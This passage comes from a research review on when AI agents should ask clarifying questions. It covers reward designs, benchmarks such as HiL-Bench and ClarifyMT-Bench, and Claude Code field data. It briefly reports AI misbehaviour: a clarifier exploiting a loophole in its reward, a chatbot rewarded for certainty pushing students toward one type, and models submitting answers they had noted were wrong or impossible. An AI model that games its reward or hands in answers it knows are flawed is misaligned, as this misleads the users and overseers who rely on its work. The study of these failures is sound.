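4. A program measures how probable the clarifier's model finds the text of the customer's true goal, before and after the exchange. The reward is the increase in average log-probability per token, so declining to ask earns exactly zero.
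5. The program does this for several candidate questions, and reinforcement learning makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

For a goal $G$ of $L$ tokens, with history $x$, question $Q$ and answer $A$, the reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{L}\bigl[\log P(G \mid x, Q, A) - \log P(G \mid x)\bigr]$$

In one case, a customer wanted to exchange a pair of sneakers and pay with a gift card. Asking the customer to confirm the new size and colour scored −0.05, because the customer only repeated what the agent already knew. Asking how they wanted to pay scored 0.65.

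This reward measures information gain without accounting for the stakes, but it counts only information about the customer's goal, which excludes most of the useless questions, such as who created a table. The clarifier still exploited a loophole in early trials. The simulated customers were so helpful that each time it asked whether they had anything to add, they would reveal the next part of the goal. The researchers switched to a stricter simulated customer who answers vague questions with "No, that's all."

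The clarifier was trained only on shop tasks and tested with five agents on 115 new shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. The average success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions and 0.3 extra steps per task. All five agents improved, by between 1.5 and 6.4 percentage points. A gain of 2.4 points for one agent is only a few tasks, so the improvement in all five is better evidence than any single agent's gain. An untrained clarifier more than four times as large asked 2.6 questions per task and slightly lowered the success rate.

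Most failures had causes other than missing information. One of the agents, Qwen3-8B, succeeded on 15.4% of tasks with no clarifier, 17.8% with the trained one, and only 18.0% when the customer explained everything at the start. As Deng and colleagues allowed more questions, success rose from about 15% to over 21%, then levelled off or fell. In theory, free information can't hurt an agent that handles it correctly, but extra conversation can distract a language model.

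The clarifier's questions also come only after the agent has used a tool. One customer wanted a cabin upgrade with a limit of $600, and the agent bought it before the clarifier raised the question of whether the limit applied to the upgrade or the whole trip. On the data team, a question after the delete command would be useless, so the check would have to come before any action that is hard to reverse.

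### Curiosity and the noisy TV

Curiosity, in AI research, is a drive or reward for reducing uncertainty whether or not the present task needs it. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a learning agent for its own prediction errors. If the agent predicts that its next observation will be $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ and it turns out to be $s_{t+1}$, the reward is the distance between them:

$$r_t = \lVert \hat{s}_{t+1} - s_{t+1} \rVert$$

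The agent goes where its predictions are poor, learns to predict what happens there, and moves on. This can work well. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on 54 games and simulations with curiosity as the only reward. One version outscored a random agent on 75% of the Atari games without seeing the score during training. In Breakout, the agent learned to stay alive because losing took it back to a familiar wall of bricks.

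The weakness is that some things stay unpredictable however long the agent watches. A television showing random images produces large prediction errors forever, so a curious agent may never leave it. Burda and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a maze with a TV that the agent could control, which let it keep rewarding itself without making progress through the maze. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) explains the failure in terms of value of information. Prediction error is a convenient substitute for that value because new places are often both surprising and useful to know about, but random images are surprising and useless. A data-team agent with this reward might keep reading a table of randomly generated session codes.

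*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes an early remedy, which was to reward agents for errors that shrink over time. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) instead train a second network to estimate how much error will remain once learning is complete, and subtract that from the current error. The reward for watching the TV then falls towards zero. In a small grid world with both predictable and random areas, their agent modelled its surroundings more accurately and learned faster than agents rewarded for raw error or for visiting new places. But an agent rewarded this way can still waste time on easily learned facts that are irrelevant to any decision.

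Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to learning about a person in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*. They trained a chatbot to teach simulated students, each of whom preferred either stories or hands-on activities. After every turn, a separate model estimated the probability of each preference, and the chatbot's reward was the increase in the probability of the correct one. A language model judged its conversations better personalised than an ordinary chatbot's in 75% of comparisons, but better overall in only 40%. When the reward was instead the increase in the logarithm of that probability, the corresponding figures were 74% and 57.5%.

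Small changes to the reward had large effects. When the chatbot earned points for a correct guess at every turn, rather than for improving its guess, it dragged out the conversation. When it was rewarded for certainty regardless of accuracy, it pushed students towards one type, and insisted on hands-on activities for a student who had just said they preferred stories. All the users were simulated. The accuracy reward also requires someone to know the right answer during training, which is hard to arrange for a company's unwritten rules.

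### Learning before a task requires it

An answer can be useful for more than one task. Suppose an agent is rightly 99% sure about a table. The owner's answer is worth 4 and costs 5, so the agent shouldn't ask about that table alone. If the same answer would settle a second table of the same kind, it is worth 8, and the agent should ask. But if the second table has only a one-in-five chance of ever coming up, the answer is worth 4.8, which is still too little. The best facts to learn early are therefore those about the organisation that apply to many tasks, such as which teams have audits. Facts that change quickly are poor candidates because they may be out of date before anyone needs them.

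An agent can do some of this learning without taking up colleagues' time. Stanford HAI's *AI Agents that “Self-Reflect” Perform Better in Changing Environments* (2023) describes "curious replay", in which an agent learns again from its most surprising past experiences instead of a random selection. In Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, this raised the best score by an AI agent from about 14 to 19, while people typically score about 50. It also made an agent quicker to investigate a new object in a familiar room. A data-team agent could likewise review surprising cases, such as a query to a supposedly unused table.

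Questions to people are more burdensome. Dong and colleagues warn that an agent which asks too often frustrates users and loses their trust, even if it calculates that each question is worthwhile. They want users to be able to decline to answer. Their model gives every question the same penalty, but the tenth interruption of the day is probably more disruptive than the first. If several agents question the same database owner, each may ignore the time the others have taken.

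An agent's questions can also intrude on people's privacy. To learn who really makes decisions, an agent may collect information about who is on sick leave, who has fallen out with whom, or who ignores the official process. Dong and colleagues recommend gathering only the data that the task needs. This conflicts directly with rewarding curiosity, because the agent is then rewarded for learning more about people regardless of the task. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent explore documents about systems and rules fairly freely, but require a specific task before it asks about individuals.

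### Looking it up or asking someone

The agent can often find an answer in the records, and looking there first is usually better than asking right away. Before checking the read log, the data-team agent was 75% sure that the table was unused. Asking the owner then would have been worth 0.75 × 10 − 5 = 2.5. There was a five-in-six chance that the log would show no reads in the last 60 days, which would raise the agent's confidence to 90% and the value of asking to 4. Otherwise the log would show a read, and the agent could leave the table alone without asking anyone. Checking the log first is therefore worth 5/6 × 4, or about 3.3, less a small amount for running the query. The agent asks fewer questions this way, and the ones it does ask are more likely to lead to a deletion.

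Deng and colleagues' rule against asking for data that tools can retrieve is a good default, but their clarifier did not always follow it. In a case they count as a success, it asked a customer whether a reservation included travel insurance, and the agent then settled the question by checking the reservation.

The rule can also fail in the other direction, because a record may be easy to retrieve but false. For example, an "owner" field may still list someone who left in the spring. Records are also little help in learning what the head of the team wants or what the unwritten rules are. The agent should generally look up what happened and ask people what they intend. When a record is old and the action would be hard to undo, the agent should both check the record and ask someone.

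### Asking when several options remain

All these calculations need payoffs, and companies rarely know what a wrong deletion would cost. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) offers a rule that doesn't need payoffs. The system, KnowNo, uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's confidence scores into a set of options with a guaranteed chance of including the right one.

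Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one metal and one plastic. A language model lists four possible actions, adds "an option not listed here", and gives each a probability. KnowNo discards every option whose probability is below a cutoff. If one option remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks a person to choose.

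To set the cutoff, the researchers collect $N$ example situations, label the right action in each, and record a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave that action. For a target success rate of $1-\epsilon$, they sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$, called $\hat{q}$. The robot then keeps every option with a probability of at least $1-\hat{q}$. With 400 examples and a target of 85%, $\hat{q}$ is the 341st score. If that score is 0.8, the cutoff is 20%. An agent that gives 60% to one meaning of "customer tables", 30% to another and 10% to a third would then keep the first two and ask its boss which one they meant.

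On average over repeated trial runs, the set includes the right option at least 85% of the time, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter cutoff so that the guarantee very probably holds for their single trial run. For tasks with several steps, they score each example by the lowest probability the model gave the right action at any step, so that the guarantee covers the whole task.

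In tests with a real kitchen robot, KnowNo asked for help in 67% of cases. A simpler method, which added up the model's probabilities until they reached a threshold, asked in 81% and chose the right plan equally often. With GPT-3.5 as its language model, which was biased towards certain answer letters, KnowNo still met its target success rate but asked in 86% of cases. A worse model makes KnowNo ask more often, whereas an overconfident agent that relies on its own value calculation asks less often.

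The guarantee depends on people giving correct help and on new situations resembling the examples. The second condition is hard to meet in a company, where a reorganisation can make last year's examples misleading. KnowNo also treats all mistakes as equally serious. An 85% target may be fine for sorting toy food, another of Ren and colleagues' tests, but at the payoffs used for the deletion example, wrongly deleting 3% of tables would lose more than deleting the other 97% would gain. Someone still has to choose $\epsilon$, and choosing it well requires at least a rough idea of how much harm a mistake would do.

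## How often agents ask when they should

A rule for deciding when to ask helps little if the agent does not notice that information is missing. Researchers can test whether it notices by giving it a task with a known gap and a simulated colleague who can supply the missing information if asked. Most benchmarks give complete instructions and check only the finished work, so an agent that guesses correctly scores as well as one that asks.

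### Gaps that appear during the work

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) takes 300 tasks from existing benchmarks and hides information that the agent needs. Half are programming tasks in large codebases, and half require writing a database query in SQL. Each gap is a blocker, meaning that information is missing, ambiguous or contradictory, and nobody can do the task correctly until it is clarified. The tasks contain 1,131 blockers, or about four each.

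About 42% of these requests are missing information, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" without defining how short a quick stop is. Another 36% are ambiguous, such as those that mention "countries in the Middle East", which people define differently. The remaining 22% contradict themselves, such as a request about schools in northern California that names schools in the south.

Human annotators wrote the blockers, and several rounds of reviewers checked them. The answer to each blocker could not appear anywhere the agent could look, and had to be hard to guess, which ruled out common defaults such as three retries. The researchers kept a task only if their reference models passed it at most 5% of the time without help and at least one model passed it close to 90% of the time when given all the answers.

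Most of the blockers surface only once the agent has started. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 11% of the blockers when it had only the written request for a database task, and it asked about 63% of them when it could also access the database. The data-team agent is in a similar position, because "delete the customer tables that nobody uses" sounds clear until the agent opens the catalogue and finds two definitions of "customer". Asking every question at the start would miss most gaps of this kind.

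The simulated colleague is a language model with a list of the task's blockers and their answers. If a question targets one of the blockers, the colleague returns the exact answer. It replies "irrelevant question" to anything else, including questions that are too broad. A question that covers two blockers gets an answer to one at most. Measured against human judgements, the colleague recognised 91% of the relevant questions, so it sometimes rejects a good one.

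The main score, Ask-F1, combines two shares. If an agent asks the questions $Q$, of which $Q_{\text{rel}}$ are relevant, and resolves the blockers $B_{\text{addr}}$ out of all the blockers $B$, then

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{|Q_{\text{rel}}|}{|Q|}, \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{|B_{\text{addr}}|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{Precision} \cdot \text{Recall}}{\text{Precision} + \text{Recall}}$$

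Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low if either is low. In the paper's example, an agent asks 50 questions about a task with five blockers and resolves four of them. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is only 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. An ordinary average of the two would be 44%. If the agent had resolved the same four blockers with five questions, its Ask-F1 would have been 80%.

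Ask-F1 gives every blocker the same weight and every needless question the same penalty. It therefore measures whether an agent finds the blockers without asking needless questions, but not how useful each answer was.

### The results in April 2026

Elfeki and colleagues tested four models, counting a task as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Tasks | Passed when told everything | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
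|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 91% | 38% | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 89% | 34% | 60% | 47% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Database | 86% | 17% | 23% | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Database | 87% | 5% | 15% | 25% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69% | 12% | 36% | 28% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 88% | 7% | 38% | 57% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Software | 64% | 2% | 31% | 61% | 38% |
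| GPT-5.3 Codex | Software | 72% | 3% | 26% | 69% | 36% |

The models could complete most of the tasks when they had the information, but few when they had to ask for it. Part of the drop arises because an agent must resolve every blocker to pass. If an agent has an independent 62% chance of resolving each of four blockers, it resolves all four in only 15% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts 38% of the time. That 38% matches Claude's score on the database tasks. Real attempts are not independent, so the exact match is partly luck, but an agent that misses about a third of the blockers can still fail most tasks.

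The model families failed in different ways. The two GPT models asked only one or two questions per task and mostly acted on wrong beliefs. In one case, GPT-5.4 had a note that a column called "economic_resilience" did not exist in the live database. It matched the phrase "stable economic conditions" to that column anyway and ran its query.

Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, many of them too broad, and found most of the blockers. On software tasks it asked only 2.7 and missed most of them. Claude Opus 4.6 asked between four and five in both settings, but its questions were much better targeted on the database tasks. Elfeki and colleagues suggest that software tasks resemble familiar engineering problems, so models fill in missing details out of habit, whereas a missing business definition is easier to notice. If that is right, an agent will be least likely to ask about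 the parts of its new workplace that resemble other workplaces.

Claude also sometimes wrote that a task was impossible as stated and then submitted an answer anyway. The paper treats this as Claude's distinctive fault, but the counts are small. When it had a colleague to ask, Claude had 20 failures in which it pursued the wrong goal or made something up. In 8 of them, it submitted an answer despite evidence that the answer was wrong. GPT-5.3 Codex did the same in 12 of 34 such failures. The evidence is stronger for differences in how often the models asked and what they asked about.

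### The leaderboard in December 2026

The public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, had changed a lot by early December. Muse Wonder 1.0 led with 79.67, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 (77.33), Grok 4.7 (76.00) and Muse Ember 1.0 (74.00). The page's explanatory text is older and still lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the best model, with 24%.

The table does not label its metric, and the text describes both Ask-F1 and the pass rate. The scores are probably pass rates over all 300 tasks. Most of them correspond to a whole number of tasks (79.67% is 239 of 300), which would be unlikely if they were Ask-F1 scores. The two GPT models from April also scored 4.33 and 9.67, close to their average pass rates then (4% and 9.5%) and far below their average Ask-F1 (27% and 33%).

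The April and December figures are not fully comparable. Claude Opus 4.6's pass rates averaged 25% in April, but it now has 38.33, and Gemini 3.1 Pro has risen from about 20% to 35.33. Scale Labs does not explain the change. The reasoning effort also differs between entries. Comparing models within the current table is safer, and the gains there are still large. Claude rose from 38.33 for Opus 4.6 to 77.33 for Fable 5.2, and the GPT series rose from 9.67 for GPT 5.4 to 68.00 for GPT 6.1 Terra.

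Better programming can't explain most of this improvement. The April models already passed 75% to 89% of the tasks when given full instructions, so when they had to ask, they mostly lacked information rather than skill. The leading agents now do about as well when they have to ask, probably because they notice far more of the gaps, ask about them and use the answers.

The pass rate doesn't show how many questions an agent asked, so one that annoyed its colleagues with 50 questions per task could still top the table. An agent also needs only one success in three attempts, while the data-team agent gets one attempt at deleting a table. The paper's check that no model could pass without help used older models, so newer ones might be better at guessing. Developers could also have trained on the tasks, since 200 of the 300 are public. There is no evidence of better guessing or of training on the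 tasks, but new Ask-F1 scores and results without the colleague would help to show whether either happened.

### Taking information out of workplace tasks

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, automated the making of such gaps. A language model picks out the pieces of information in a task's instructions and sorts them into four kinds:

- goals, or what to produce ("Write the summary", but of what, and for whom?);
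- constraints, or the limits and criteria ("List top customers", by revenue or by number of orders?);
- inputs, or which data and systems to use ("the customer table", in which database?);
- context, or the background that people take for granted ("Send the report to the team", but which team?).

The model also estimates how much each piece matters and how easily an agent could guess it. The software then deletes one or two pieces, or it can replace a piece with something vague, such as "the file". Vague wording can be harder for agents because it can lead them to guess confidently when a missing piece might have made them ask.

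Deleting information doesn't always create a need to ask, so the researchers ran agents several times on each version and compared the results. If every run failed, the gap was "outcome-critical". If some runs succeeded but the results differed, it was "divergent". If all the runs reached the same correct result, it was "benign", because the agents could evidently work out what was missing. The researchers discarded versions that had turned into other tasks, such as "Find all users aged 18 to 34" with the ages removed, which is a clear request for all users.

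This is a better test than asking someone whether an instruction sounds ambiguous, though the labels depend on the agents that did the runs. The final set has 285 task versions from three benchmarks, including TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software company.

The researchers then let five models question a simulated user. The table shows how many percentage points this added to each model's pass rate. The gain per question, in brackets, is small because it is the total gain divided by the number of questions asked across all runs.

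| Model | Tool-use tasks | Office tasks | Programming tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +31.0 (0.15) | +7.1 (0.08) | no result |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +32.0 (0.17) | +5.9 (0.04) | 0.0 (0.00) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +26.0 (0.16) | +4.8 (0.24) | +4.0 (0.06) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +21.0 (0.15) | +4.2 (0.10) | −1.0 (0.00) |
| GPT-5.2 | +32.0 (0.07) | +6.5 (0.04) | +22.0 (0.08) |

On the tool-use tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of runs and gained no more than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which asked in 73%. On the programming tasks, GPT-5.2 gained 22 points from its habit of asking, while Sonnet asked in only 11% of runs and gained nothing.

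Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question, which it achieved on the office tasks, but it asked in only 18% of those runs and improved less than GPT-5.2 did. Gain per question makes agents that rarely ask look better than they are. It is also an average, while an agent deciding whether to ask needs to know the value of the next question. For example, a tenth question that prevents a bad deletion is worth asking even if the previous nine were useless.

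Agents can also adjust how often they ask based on what they are told about the person's availability. Over 300 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when its instructions described a supervisor sitting beside it and waiting to help. When they described a busy executive, it asked less than half as many, 124, and the benefit from asking, measured as progress through each task, fell by about a third, from 25.6 to 16.7 points.

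### Noticing, asking and using the answer

An agent that fails to clear up a gap may not have noticed it, may have asked a poor question, or may have ignored a good answer. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested these three steps separately. They had a language model shorten the descriptions of 500 real software problems to remove details, and gave the full versions to a simulated user. The scores are out of date because the models are from 2025 or earlier, but testing the steps separately is still useful.

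In a test of whether they notice missing information, agents received either the full or the shortened description of a problem and chose whether to ask questions. With a neutral instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions on 44% of the shortened problems. When it was told that questions were critical to success, that share fell to 18%, and it asked needlessly on only 3% of the full ones. Stronger instructions did not work for every model. Llama 3.1 70B began asking questions on nearly every problem, whether or not anything was missing, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked.

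To test how well agents ask questions, the researchers required every agent to question the user and estimated how much new information it got. Qwen 3 Coder got about as much as Claude Sonnet 4 but asked six questions per problem, while Claude asked four. Claude read the code first and asked only about what it could not find there. DeepSeek-v2 often asked about technical details that the user was unlikely to know.

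Using the answers was a separate skill from getting them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 obtained almost the same amount of information, but Sonnet solved 39.6% of the problems and Haiku 26.8%, though some of that gap reflects Sonnet's better programming. Qwen 3 Coder is a clearer case. When the user told it which files to change, it still searched the code for them, and it did slightly worse on those problems than on the others. When allowed to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many problems as it did with full descriptions, while Llama solved 54% as many.

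Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, found a similar split between noticing and asking. Their benchmark, DiscoBench, has 211 multi-step web searches, mostly in Chinese, containing 463 ambiguities. About 95% of the questions Qwen3.6-Max asked were good ones, but it asked only 0.07 per task because it rarely detected a need to ask.

DiscoBench also compares asking with guessing. Agents got past an ambiguous step 93.4% of the time when they searched and then asked, 56.5% when they guessed straight away, and 51.9% when they searched heavily and then guessed. In the last case, they had probably found several candidates and kept looking for a way to choose, when only the user could say which one they meant. Agents may search more when a step is harder, so the lower figure doesn't prove that the extra searching did harm. The score for asking is also high partly because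 the simulated user always has a clue that resolves the ambiguity.

Agents that write long research reports ask even less. Wen, Dong and colleagues studied three of them in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (October 2026). They found that researchers who reworded a question after an unsatisfactory answer had often left out the scope, the right technical term or a preference the first time. They then removed such details from questions in three existing benchmarks.

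With all these details gone, the agents noticed nothing wrong in 48% to 93% of cases, depending on the agent and the benchmark. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and continued. GPT-5.4 asked the user in 13% to 18% of cases, and the other two agents did so in 2% or fewer. The agents may have asked less often because they had to return the question instead of a report.

The reports met 26% to 65% fewer of the original question's requirements, by the benchmarks' own scoring. Some loss was unavoidable because the agents never saw those requirements. More worryingly, the citations were about as accurate as before, so someone who checked them could easily miss that the report answered a different question.

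### What happens with real users

Field data come from real users but don't include a list of blockers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On those complex tasks, it also asked more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to Anthropic's summary as reposted by CFA UK, an association of investment professionals.

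New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages. Experienced users also more often let the agent act without approval for each step. They seem to have moved from checking everything in advance to stepping in when something looked wrong.

| Why Claude Code stopped | | Why people interrupted it | |
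|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
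| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The agent asks more when the work is harder, which is encouraging but doesn't show that it asks when it should. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that features such as a planning mode could affect the figures. Claude also assigned the categories. The most useful figure may be that people supplied context or a correction in 32% of interruptions. In at least some of those cases, the agent could have asked first. Nobody can count the cases in which it should have asked and the user never noticed.

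An agent can also act on a wrong assumption for some time before anyone has a natural chance to catch it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026. In those sessions, the agent took around ten actions on average after each user message, and sometimes more than 100. People made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of the decisions on how to do it. On the data team, the boss would decide to clear out unused tables, and the agent would decide which log counts as proof that a table is unused.

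### What simulated users leave out

The benchmarks' simulated users reply at once, stay polite and usually know the answer. The simulated colleague in HiL-Bench returns an exact value. LHAW's instructions to the agent mention a "busy executive", but the simulated user never gets busy or annoyed. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than real ones, and Tao and colleagues say that theirs may miss the noise and unpredictability of real conversations.

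*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,120 short conversations with six types of simulated user. One type answers precisely, and the others are vague, go off topic, contradict themselves, say something false or refuse to answer. After each of the user's replies, the model must either ask again or answer the original request.

The ten models did worst with people who refused to answer. The models kept asking, and made the right choice only 44% of the time on average. Even after a precise reply, they were right only 66% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was very good at following up a false reply (94%) but often asked again when the user had already given a clear answer (37%). A single instruction to ask more would probably make this repeated asking worse.

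ClarifyMT-Bench also counts going ahead as the right response when a user refuses to answer. That may be fine for a film recommendation, but if the owner of a database table won't say whether anyone uses it, the agent should leave the table alone, and the benchmark doesn't include that option. Its false replies are also fairly easy to spot, such as the claim that Paris is the capital of Germany. General knowledge won't help when a table's owner wrongly says "nobody has used that for years". The agent would have to compare the reply with the logs or with what someone else says.

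None of these benchmarks tests how agents handle slow answers. A real owner might reply after two days, by which time the agent has moved on to other work or the session has ended. In the meantime, the agent has to decide whether to wait, continue with something reversible or ask someone else, and it has to remember why it asked. Partial answers are harder still, because a reply like "Should be fine, but check with finance" leaves the first question open and adds a second.

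How people respond to a question also depends on how many they have already been asked. HiL-Bench's simulated colleague treats the fiftieth question like the first, but a person might stop reading the messages or approve whatever the agent suggests to be left alone. That approval would look like confirmation of the agent's belief.

In other ways, simulated users are less helpful than real ones. The simulated colleague in HiL-Bench dismisses a question that is too broad, whereas a person would often ask what the agent means, or answer a different question that turns out to matter more. For example, if an agent asks a table's owner whether the table is still in use, the owner might say no, and then mention that the auditors complained the last time somebody deleted it.

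## Training and instructing agents to ask

Developers can improve the questions an agent asks by training the model, or by changing its instructions and software instead. Both approaches have worked, but the gains vary widely between models, and most of the evidence comes from tests with simulated users.

### Why ordinary training favours an answer

Developers commonly train a model by having people compare several replies to the same message and rewarding the kind they prefer. Raters usually see each reply with only the conversation that came before it, so a question looks like an incomplete answer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2025), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, give the example "Who is the highest paid football player?" A rater thinking of soccer will prefer a reply that names Cristiano Ronaldo to one that asks which sport the user means,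 even though Ronaldo is the wrong answer for anyone who meant American football.

Rewards for finished tasks have a similar effect. If every training task comes with complete instructions, a question can never raise the reward. Scale Labs, which built HiL-Bench, points out that neither kind of training penalises an agent for confidently solving the wrong problem. Zhang and colleagues offer their explanation as speculation, but results from changing the reward support it.

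### Rewarding what a question leads to

An early method, *STaR-GATE* (2024), trained a model on those of its own conversations that ended in a good result. Its main weakness, as Li, Wu and Meng note in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), is that a good result doesn't show which question in the conversation helped.

Raters would normally label which replies a model should prefer. Zhang and colleagues instead simulate the next turns with users who meant different things by the same question, and prefer the reply that gets the most users to the answer they wanted. If some users mean soccer and others mean American football, asking which sport they mean helps both groups. Asking whether they have a specific time period in mind doesn't, because both groups say "currently" and the model still has to guess the sport. The labels therefore favour useful questions over questions in general.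 This method improved the model's score for matching users' expected answers by 5% over standard labelling.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to longer conversations. If $h$ is the conversation so far, $m$ a possible reply and $f$ one way the conversation might continue, the reward for $m$ is the average value of the whole conversation:

$$\text{MR}(m \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(f \mid h,\, m)}\bigl[R^*(h, m, f)\bigr]$$

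The value $R^*$ combines the quality of the final result with a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. A second language model simulates the user to generate the continuations. Looking two turns ahead gave most of the benefit with a reasonable amount of computation.

In one example, a user wants a program that splits a text file into words. The untrained model writes one immediately and, without being asked, converts everything to lower case and removes common words. The trained model first asks about such choices. A judge that rated only the immediate reply for helpfulness preferred the untrained model's program, even though it was wrong. A reward for correct code gave both replies zero, because the program was wrong and the question contained no code. Only the reward that accounted for later turns in the conversation clearly favoured the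 question.

Wu and colleagues trained the small model Llama-3.1-8B on simulated writing, coding and mathematics sessions. One trained version had an average pass rate of 13.0% on coding problems and 16.5% accuracy in mathematics, compared with 11.0% and 12.5% for the untrained model when it was prompted to ask questions. These are modest gains from a low base. A study of 201 people, who each wrote a document with the original, prompted or trained model, is more persuasive. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model. People also spent 10.4% less time with it than with the original model, and 15.6% less than with the prompted model, which often asked unnecessary questions. One user of the prompted model complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". One user of the trained model also had to repeat information.

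### A reward for each useful question

Elfeki and colleagues used HiL-Bench to train an agent as well as to test it. Because each task comes with a list of its blockers, a program can tell immediately whether a question was relevant. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The agent starts a task and may question the simulated colleague at any point.
2. Each question that targets a blocker earns 0.3. Each one that is irrelevant, or repeats a blocker already resolved, costs 0.1.
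3. At the end, the agent earns the share of the task's blockers that it found, from 0 to 1.
4. Reinforcement learning makes behaviour with a higher total more likely.

The total reward includes nothing for completing the task. With four blockers, finding one adds $0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55$ to the score and a miss subtracts 0.1, so asking a question raises the expected score if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a new blocker. This discourages the worst spam. An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four blockers out of five would score −2.6, while one that asks nothing would score 0. But with four blockers, an agent would still gain slightly by asking five useless questions for every useful one, and few colleagues would put up with that.

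The researchers trained Qwen3 32B, a mid-sized open-weight model, separately on 120 database tasks and 120 software tasks, and tested it on 30 new tasks of each kind. As before, Ask-F1 combines the precision and recall of the agent's questions.

| Test tasks | Ask-F1 before | Ask-F1 after | Passed before | Passed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 18% | 46% | 11% | 24% |
| Software | 4% | 21% | 1% | 7% |

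The improvement in passes is about four more database tasks and two more software tasks, out of 30 of each. The improvement in asking is larger and easier to trust.

Training on one kind of task also helped with the other. A chart in the *HiL Bench* paper appears to show an Ask-F1 of about 30% on database tasks after training only on software tasks, and about 12% on software tasks after training only on database tasks. The gain is a little under half of that from training on the same kind of task. Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general skill, detecting uncertainty that it can't resolve alone. But the model could have learned something simpler, that tasks like these always have a few gaps worth asking about, because every HiL-Bench task contains blockers and the same simulated colleague answers in both domains. Testing the model on complete tasks, where it should ask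 no questions, would help to separate the two explanations.

### Separate rewards for when and what to ask

Li, Wu and Meng included clear requests in training. Their method, CIGAsk, has separate rewards for asking at the right time and for asking something informative. It applies to questions about given material, such as "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" for a financial table that covers both 2018 and 2019.

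1. The model reads the question and the table. It can reason, ask the user something (up to three times) or answer.
2. GPT-4o plays the user. It knows which year the user meant but not the answer, and its instructions are to reveal only what the model asks for and to push back on vague questions.
3. A frozen copy of the model, which does not change during training, calculates how probable the right answer is with the user's reply and with that reply removed. The clarifying question earns 0.3 times the difference in log-probability, within limits.
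4. The final answer earns up to 1 for its overlap with the right answer.
5. A timing reward adds 0.3 if the model asked about an ambiguous request. It subtracts 0.3 if the model failed to ask about an ambiguous request or asked about a clear one. Answering a clear request directly earns nothing extra.

If $y^*$ is the right answer, $u$ the user's reply and $h$ the conversation up to that reply, the difference in step 3 is

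$$\text{IG} = \log P_{\text{frozen}}(y^* \mid h, u) - \log P_{\text{frozen}}(y^* \mid h)$$

If a reply raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 60%, the log probability rises by $\log 3$, or about 1.1, and the question earns a reward of 0.33. "Could you provide more context?" earns little because the user only restates the request, while "Which period are you asking about?" earns more because the user replies with the year. The reward resembles the one Deng and colleagues used for their clarifier, except that it measures progress towards the right answer instead of towards the text of the user's goal.

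On the main test, CIGAsk raised the answer score of Qwen2.5-7B to 0.795 out of 1. The same model had scored 0.581 after learning from example conversations alone, which left it never asking anything. When the researchers merely prompted the untrained model to choose between asking and answering, it asked about 33% of the ambiguous requests and 41% of the clear ones, so it was worse than indiscriminate. Removing each reward in turn shows what it contributed:

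| Training rewards | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
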